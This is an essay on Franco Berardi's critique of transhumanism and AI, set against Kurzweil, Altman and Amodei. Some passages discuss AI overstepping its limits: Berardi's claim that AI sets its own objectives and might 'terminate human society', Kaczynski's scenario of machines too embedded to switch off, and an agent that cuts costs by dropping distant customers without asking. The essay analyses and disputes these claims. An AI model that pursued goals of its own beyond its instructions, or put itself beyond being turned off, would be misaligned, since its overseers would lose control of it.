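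Berardi contributed to e-flux's *Art Without Death*, a book of conversations on Cosmism. The publisher introduces it by asking whether biotechnology will bring long life to a rich elite or immortality to all. Fedorov wanted immortality for all, so one of transhumanism's main ambitions did not begin as a product for the rich.

In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, Genovese gives an example of the same ambition taking two social forms. The Cosmist Alexander Bogdanov saw exchanges of blood between young and old as comradely. The company Ambrosia later tested the benefits of young blood for older people and charged them between $8,000 and $12,000.

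### Transhumanism without capitalism

James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who edited the transhumanism issue of *New Proposals*, argue that Marxism and transhumanism are opposed for historical rather than logical reasons. They point to socialist forerunners of transhumanism such as Bogdanov, Haldane and the scientist J. D. Bernal, and to passages where Marx himself calls for overcoming natural limits. But they agree with Berardi about the present, saying that most transhumanism has been strongly pro-capitalist since a libertarian group, the extropians, took it up in the 1990s. They note that Kurzweil expects the Singularity to transform even death but still expects a need for "business models". They want Marxists to help separate transhumanism from capital.

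Other contributors to the issue are more sceptical. Jeff Noonan thinks transhumanism and Marxism have incompatible goals, because transhumanists want to overcome the limits of organic life and Marxists want to overcome class oppression. But a society could try to pursue both goals at once. Lachlan Ross's view is closer to Berardi's. He interprets the bliss promised after the Singularity as capital absorbing the worker's body, which would then create value constantly and without pay.

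Berardi could reply to Steinhoff and Kjøsen that a socialist who treats the mind as a computation makes the same mistake as Google. That reply would be consistent, but it would mean the mistake is not specifically capitalist. His own proposals also count against a necessary link between transhumanism and capitalism. In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma*, he includes neuroengineering in the platform through which he hopes knowledge workers will organise themselves, so he accepts that people could reshape their brains for purposes other than profit.

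Berardi argued in *The Soul at Work* that capital has colonised the soul. Andrew Pilsch, who defends transhumanism as utopian thought, replies that if capitalism now exploits the mind, a way of thinking that aims to expand the mind could be "a potent antidote". He draws on the critic Fredric Jameson, who treats utopia as a method of imagining alternatives to capitalism, not as a plan for a perfect place.

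Pilsch concedes that today's movement only partly fulfils this hope. He describes a "domesticated" strain that turns transhumanism into a lifestyle brand. FM-2030 published more than two hundred pages of magazine-style quizzes for readers who wanted to know how transhuman they were. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman founded a company that sells supplements to people who hope to survive until radical life extension arrives. The belief helps sell the product, so the company is better evidence for Berardi's view than Kurzweil's job at Google is. Pilsch shows that transhumanism could oppose capitalism, but he looks for much of that potential in writers who worked long before the present movement, such as the modernist poet Mina Loy.

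### Animism for the rich

The Italian theorist Matteo Pasquinelli offers a rival reading of the Singularity in *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* (2016), where he calls artificial intelligence "animism for the rich". He says that people have always imagined minds in things they do not understand, and that Californian engineers now do this with supercomputers. In his view, machine learning imitates society more than it imitates an individual mind. It extracts patterns, including prejudices, from what millions of people do, and is then used for industrial planning, marketing, policing and finance.

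Pasquinelli concludes that believing in the autonomy of AI means supporting the autonomy of capital against society. For example, a bank manager can tell a rejected loan applicant that the algorithm decided, although the bank's staff chose the data and set the threshold for approval.

This criticism also applies to Berardi. He compares the automatic procedures in language to a "posthumanist God" whose force is inscrutable and superior to human will, and in 2019 he writes of a "self-building automaton". This repeats part of the story that Pasquinelli wants to expose, although Berardi also says in the 2019 essay that a demented society governs and applies artificial intelligence. Pasquinelli's version is more useful politically because it directs attention to companies, which governments can tax or regulate. But he goes too far in asserting that machine intelligence will never be autonomous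 from humankind, since engineers may be inclined to see minds everywhere and still build a machine that acts independently.

In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026), Vinícius Portella attacks the hope for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that matches humans at nearly all mental tasks. He treats this hope as the secular religion of a technology oligarchy, and recalls that Kurzweil, when asked whether God exists, answered "Not yet." Following Pasquinelli's later work, he argues that AI companies turn the general intellect into private property by training their systems on the work of countless people, including writers and artists who never gave permission. This strengthens Berardi's charge, because the companies now use society's accumulated language directly as raw material.

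Portella also says that AI models cannot reason in any meaningful sense and that their progress is slowing. Both claims are wrong. Models have continued to improve quickly, and in 2026 they solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. This progress makes AGI hard to dismiss as a delusion, but it also makes the question of who owns the models more urgent, because a company with a capable model can profit from automating thought whether or not its founders expect to live forever.

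## What does he mean by the end of human agency, and how does that compare with optimistic forecasts?

Berardi doubts that anybody can still change what AI does. If nobody can, taxing or regulating the companies that own it won't help. In "Transhuman", he explains his doubt by separating history from evolution. Historical events happen at a size and speed that people can perceive, discuss and influence through politics. Anything too large, small, fast or slow for that belongs to evolution. He says a meteorite that destroyed London would have historical effects but would not itself be a historical event.

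Berardi uses "the end of human agency" to mean that more and more of social life is passing from history to evolution. People still make choices, but their choices no longer direct what happens.

### How markets outrun politics

Berardi's main example is finance. He cites the journalist Scott Patterson's claim that high-speed traders can buy and sell stocks thousands of times a second. Political decisions take days or months, and carrying them out takes years. A financial transfer can therefore change a country's prospects overnight, before its parliament has met.

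Berardi expects the objection that people designed these systems and could redesign them. He replies that the effects of voluntary actions "condense into automatisms", which nobody can later undo by an act of will. For example, a government might choose to borrow abroad to pay for pensions. Later governments did not make that choice, but they must keep lenders confident whenever the debt falls due, and the lenders' software may sell the country's bonds within a second of a bad inflation figure.

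He adds that digital technology is changing how people think and will eventually alter the brain itself. He calls the outcome "a sort of neuro-totalitarianism". In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma*, Berardi describes something like a swarm, an image he takes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Everyone follows built-in rules, and the group acts in a coordinated way with nobody in command.

Speed alone does not put events beyond political control, because slow institutions can make rules for them in advance. American stock exchanges stop trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, so officials don't have to react faster than traders. This happened four times in March 2020. Berardi's point about hardened decisions is stronger, because a country that depends on foreign lenders really does have fewer options, whatever its voters want. But he treats very costly options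 as impossible. Governments have defaulted on debts and left currency unions, usually at great cost.

### Bill Joy's borrowed warning

Berardi uses the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, to counter Kurzweil. Joy published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in 2000, after a conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. Berardi quotes what he takes to be Joy's crucial point, that running society may become so complex that only machines can make the necessary decisions, and people will depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

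Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote that passage, not Joy. Joy was quoting it from Kurzweil's own book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. So Kurzweil had published the warning before Joy did, and the two men are less opposed than Berardi suggests.

Kaczynski's crimes do not make the argument wrong. He also described a second possibility, which Berardi quotes too, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the large systems. The two futures call for different responses, because other people can try to take control away from an elite but cannot vote out a machine. Berardi's later writing concentrates on the first possibility. Joy thought people could still act, and proposed giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

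### The cognitive automaton

By 2023 Berardi had a larger example than finance, the "cognitive automaton", his name for the linked automatic procedures and AI systems that take over human mental work. In *The Completion*, Berardi says he expects many systems, each replacing a particular skill, to join into a global one, rather than a single android that perfectly imitates a person.

In *Unheimlich*, Berardi claims that this automaton sets ends as well as means. A welding robot carries out a task that somebody has chosen, but AI, he says, can "establish its own objectives". In *The Completion*, he argues that a machine able to perfect its procedures will also tend to modify its purposes. That doesn't follow, because a chess program that improves by playing against itself still aims at checkmate.

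A weaker version of the claim is true. An AI agent told to "cut our delivery costs" has to choose its own intermediate goals, and might decide to drop the customers who live furthest away. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they made many such choices before anyone looked at the result.

Berardi rejects the usual remedy, aligning AI with human values, for two reasons. First, he argues that people have never agreed on universal ethical rules, so any values engineers build in will be those of one culture or economic interest, presented as universal. Second, he says that in practice humans align themselves with machines. Job applicants already do this when they rewrite a CV so that screening software can read it.

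The second reason describes something real, though people and machines can adapt to each other at the same time. The first reason is weaker than he thinks. People who disagree about abortion can agree that an AI should not delete their files without asking. The OpenAI statement Berardi quotes also has two aims, to match human values and to "follow human intent", and a machine can follow instructions without any universal ethics. But it matters whose instructions it follows, and Berardi is right that engineers cannot settle that by technical means.

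In his view, the automaton develops alongside chaos and so does not bring order. In *The poet and the engineer*, the published transcript of a conversation in Berlin, Berardi (2025) describes chaos much as he describes the gap between cyberspace and cybertime, with information arriving faster than a brain can consciously process it. Automatic procedures are meant to relieve this, but rival companies and states each build their own, which adds to the information. If an employer gets 2,000 applications for one job and buys software to reject most of them, applicants respond by using AI to apply for ten times as many jobs. The employer then needs stronger software, and hiring has become worse for everyone even though they all acted sensibly.

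This loop is the most useful part of Berardi's theory because it explains how automation and disorder can grow together. His next claim is much weaker. He says that the automaton has a mission to impose order, that human drives obstruct it, and that it may remove this obstacle by "terminating human society". He never explains how a loose collection of devices, built by competitors for different purposes, would come to share a mission.

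### Parrots and context

Berardi calls language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues made famous in 2021. It implies that the models string words together by probability, without understanding them. Yet in the same essay he predicts that they will write software and greatly accelerate innovation, above all in AI itself. The prediction has proved more accurate than the label, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and a model that solves an open problem in mathematics is not repeating a proof it has read.

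More specifically, Berardi accepts that models handle syntax, but says they cannot recognise the pragmatics of living contexts, because this takes the experience of a body. Pragmatics is the part of meaning that depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what situation. For example, "It's cold in here" can be a request to shut the window.

Experiments count against him, at least for written language. *A Fine-Grained Comparison of Pragmatic Language Understanding in Humans and Language Models* (Hu et al., 2023) gave people and models the same questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests and other non-literal speech. The largest models were highly accurate and, like people, tended to choose the literal meaning when they were wrong, but they had trouble when the answer depended on a breach of social expectations. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et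 al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 recognised indirect requests at least as well as people did, but was worse at spotting a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could draw the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Both experiments used models that are now old.

Berardi could reply that a written test does part of the task for the model. If a story mentions that a friend said "I'm fine" in a flat voice, its author has already noticed the voice and put it into words. This does limit what these experiments show. But current models also take in sound and images, so researchers can test whether they pick up a tone of voice, and a lack of bodily experience does not settle the question in advance.

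### Can anyone pause?

In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Berardi called the proposed pause unrealistic. He argued that under economic competition and war, every technique that increases productive or destructive power will eventually be used, so nobody can stop the automaton from building itself.

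The laboratories did not pause, so he was right about the letter, but his general rule is too strong. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew thirty years later.

A small pause has now happened in AI as well. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

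A leading company can hold back while its rivals continue, which contradicts Berardi's rule. But if the forecasters are roughly right, a voluntary delay by one company changes very little. A binding agreement among many companies or governments remains possible, but Berardi dismisses the idea without examining how one might work.

### What the optimists expect

Amodei has also written one of the most detailed optimistic forecasts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggests that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, three days before Berardi spoke in Berlin. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updates the forecasts he made in 2005.

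Altman comes close to Berardi on one danger. He calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences at the expense of long-term ones. He also says that the industry is "building a brain for the world", which could describe the cognitive automaton. But Altman thinks people can decide what this brain is for. He wants society to agree on broad limits and calls for a conversation about them to start soon, whereas Berardi considers conversation too slow.

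Amodei is less confident about the political outcome. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace by itself. He proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, keep key resources from its adversaries and offer to share the benefits with countries that join. This plan relies on elected governments to do more than Berardi thinks they can. It also depends on the rivalry that Berardi blames for making AI unstoppable, since a coalition trying to stay ahead has a strong reason not to slow down.

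Kurzweil believes the choice between human and machine control will eventually disappear because the two will merge. He expects nanobots to connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and he regards the added intelligence as an extension of the person. Berardi expects the reverse, saying that people who adapt to machines become better at dealing with them and worse at communicating with one another. Neither has direct evidence, because nobody has such a connection. Much would depend on who ran the servers, since someone who rented part of their ability to think could lose it by missing a payment. Berardi's suspicion of companies is more helpful here than his theory of the self.

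Amodei thinks uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within the period he discusses. For that period, he hopes AI will help to cure most mental illness and let people have more of their best moments. In *The Neuroplastic Dilemma*, Berardi fears a "social lobotomy", in which drugs or surgery remove whatever makes people unable to bear the world as it is. An employer might well prefer medicating staff to shortening their shifts. But a woman who recovers from severe depression can usually do more of what she wants, including organise a strike. Berardi gives no way to distinguish treatment that increases agency from the kind he fears.

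The optimists differ over who will benefit. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He wants superintelligence to be cheap and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Kurzweil expects falling prices to spread the gains, as they did with mobile phones. Amodei says he is less sure that AI can reduce inequality than that it can invent technologies, and his dream scenario is annual growth of 20 per cent in poor countries.

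Berardi thinks the gains will go to capital, as he says they did with earlier automation. In *My suggestion is* (2025), Typesetter Publishing's interview about the Chinese edition of his book *The Second Coming*, he says that Europeans now have to work much more than forty hours a week. Many do, but he exaggerates, since Eurostat puts the average EU working week at about 36 hours. His worry about distribution doesn't depend on that claim. Altman and Amodei both treat a fair distribution as something people still have to bring about, and neither explains what would make the owners of AI agree to it.

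### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's forecast that billions of nanobots would scan living brains in the 2020s looks unlikely to come true. Nobody had done anything of the kind by December 2026, which left three years for the technology to go from almost nothing to billions of robots in a living person.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, looks much better. Many experts thought it absurdly early when he made the forecast, but models now exceed most people at a wide range of intellectual work. Engineers trained these models mainly on enormous quantities of text, without first doing the detailed brain scanning he described. He may therefore be right about the date but wrong about the method, and the success of language models is little evidence for the parts of his vision that do need nanobots.

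### From the engineer to the deserter

Berardi did not always think that agency was ending. In 2014 he presented neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to change, as a dilemma. People could adapt to an intolerable world by deadening their compassion, or knowledge workers could reorganise the general intellect for themselves. Berardi had already tried the second course. In 2011 he and a group of artists and activists founded the European School for Social Imagination, which held conferences in San Marino, Barcelona and Kassel. He expected students to occupy Europe's universities for long periods, but he later wrote, "I was wrong." Students had to work, and insecure jobs had destroyed the solidarity that a lasting movement needed.

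By November 2022, Berardi had begun to recommend doing less. In *What Is (Not) to Be Done*, an interview with Kunstkritikk, he said that withdrawing energy could "break the castle of power". He called this desertion, and his examples included Russians who fled conscription, Americans who did not return to work after the pandemic, young Italians who did not vote, and women who have fewer children. When the interviewer asked whether desertion was a privilege not available to everyone, Berardi replied that he was interpreting events, not appealing to anyone. Three years later, he told Typesetter Publishing, "My suggestion is: desertion."

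His examples of desertion have little in common. A man who crosses a border to avoid killing people has made a decision, but a couple may have one child because they can't afford a second bedroom. Calling them deserters treats their lack of choice as deliberate. Refusing to vote also leaves the decision to those who do.

In Berlin in June 2025, Berardi said that his hope for a marriage between "the poet and the engineer" had failed. He had hoped that artists would heal the engineers' divided minds and that both would change the world. He said the Occupy protests of 2011 were an attempt at this and changed nothing. He also announced that this was his last public talk, because each talk forced him to choose between offering hope and telling the truth.

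His evidence that solidarity had become impossible included an Italian referendum held that month. He said that 40 per cent of those who voted had supported better conditions for Italian workers but refused easier citizenship for migrants. In fact, only about 35 per cent voted against the citizenship proposal, and some of them also opposed the labour proposals. Nearly two thirds of those who voted were willing to extend rights to migrants, although the result does not show that most Italians favoured the change, because turnout was only about 30 per cent and many opponents stayed at home.

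In September he told Typesetter Publishing that the human mind "will not resist the capture" by AI. He quoted the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who predicts a world divided between people who can write and people who cannot, and who thinks some kinds of thinking require writing. Berardi concludes that AI disables thought, but he leaves out Graham's ending, which compares writing to physical strength. Most jobs no longer make people strong, so strong people are now those who choose to exercise, and Graham expects that clever people will likewise be those who choose to be. That would be a serious loss for everyone who doesn't make that choice, but much less than the end of thinking.

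Berardi's pessimism broadened further in 2026. In the Spanish-language journal article *Lo que no podemos saber* ("What We Cannot Know"), Berardi (2026) calls the automaton the Leviathan of the century and considers the end of human civilisation by 2100 inevitable. He sees philosophy's remaining task as offering care and meaning during the collapse. Yet he also says he is laughing at himself, and invites readers to join his game without entirely believing in it.

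A year earlier, the media theorist Felix Stalder had looked for a less final reading of *Unheimlich*. In *From Baudrillardian Superintelligence to Bifo's Pessismism*, a post to the nettime mailing list, Stalder (2025) calls the essay "very dark" but finds two ideas in it that support such a reading. Berardi borrows from the anthropologist Ernesto De Martino the idea that a world ends when a society can no longer interpret it, so other societies may still understand what the liberal West cannot. Berardi also follows Yuk Hui in saying that different cultures use technology within different views of the cosmos, so some of them might put it to better purposes than extraction. Stalder names no society that has done so, but his first point is strong because Berardi admitted to Kunstkritikk that the world he saw ending was the Western one, "which, however, we have always considered as the world".

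In May 2026, Berardi returned to electoral politics. In *An apocalyptic left-wing culture must emerge* (Berardi, 2026), he asks the European left to dissolve itself and form an emergency front before the elections due in several Mediterranean countries in 2027. His programme includes a maximum working week of thirty-six hours, equal pay rises for all, no military spending and legal status for 500,000 migrants. He calls the programme unrealistic, but says that only an unrealistic one can compete with the right's myths. He justifies the attempt by saying, as he did at the end of *The Completion*, that people should think about the inevitable and the unpredictable at the same time.

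The programme is hard to reconcile with his theory. He says no political effort can reverse the division of the workforce, but a few paragraphs later he praises Spain for giving migrants legal status and notes that its economy is growing by 3 per cent. He credits its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, with courageous decisions that have so far contained the far right. If that is true, a government working at the ordinary speed of politics has changed the lives of half a million people in a country as exposed to automated finance as its neighbours.
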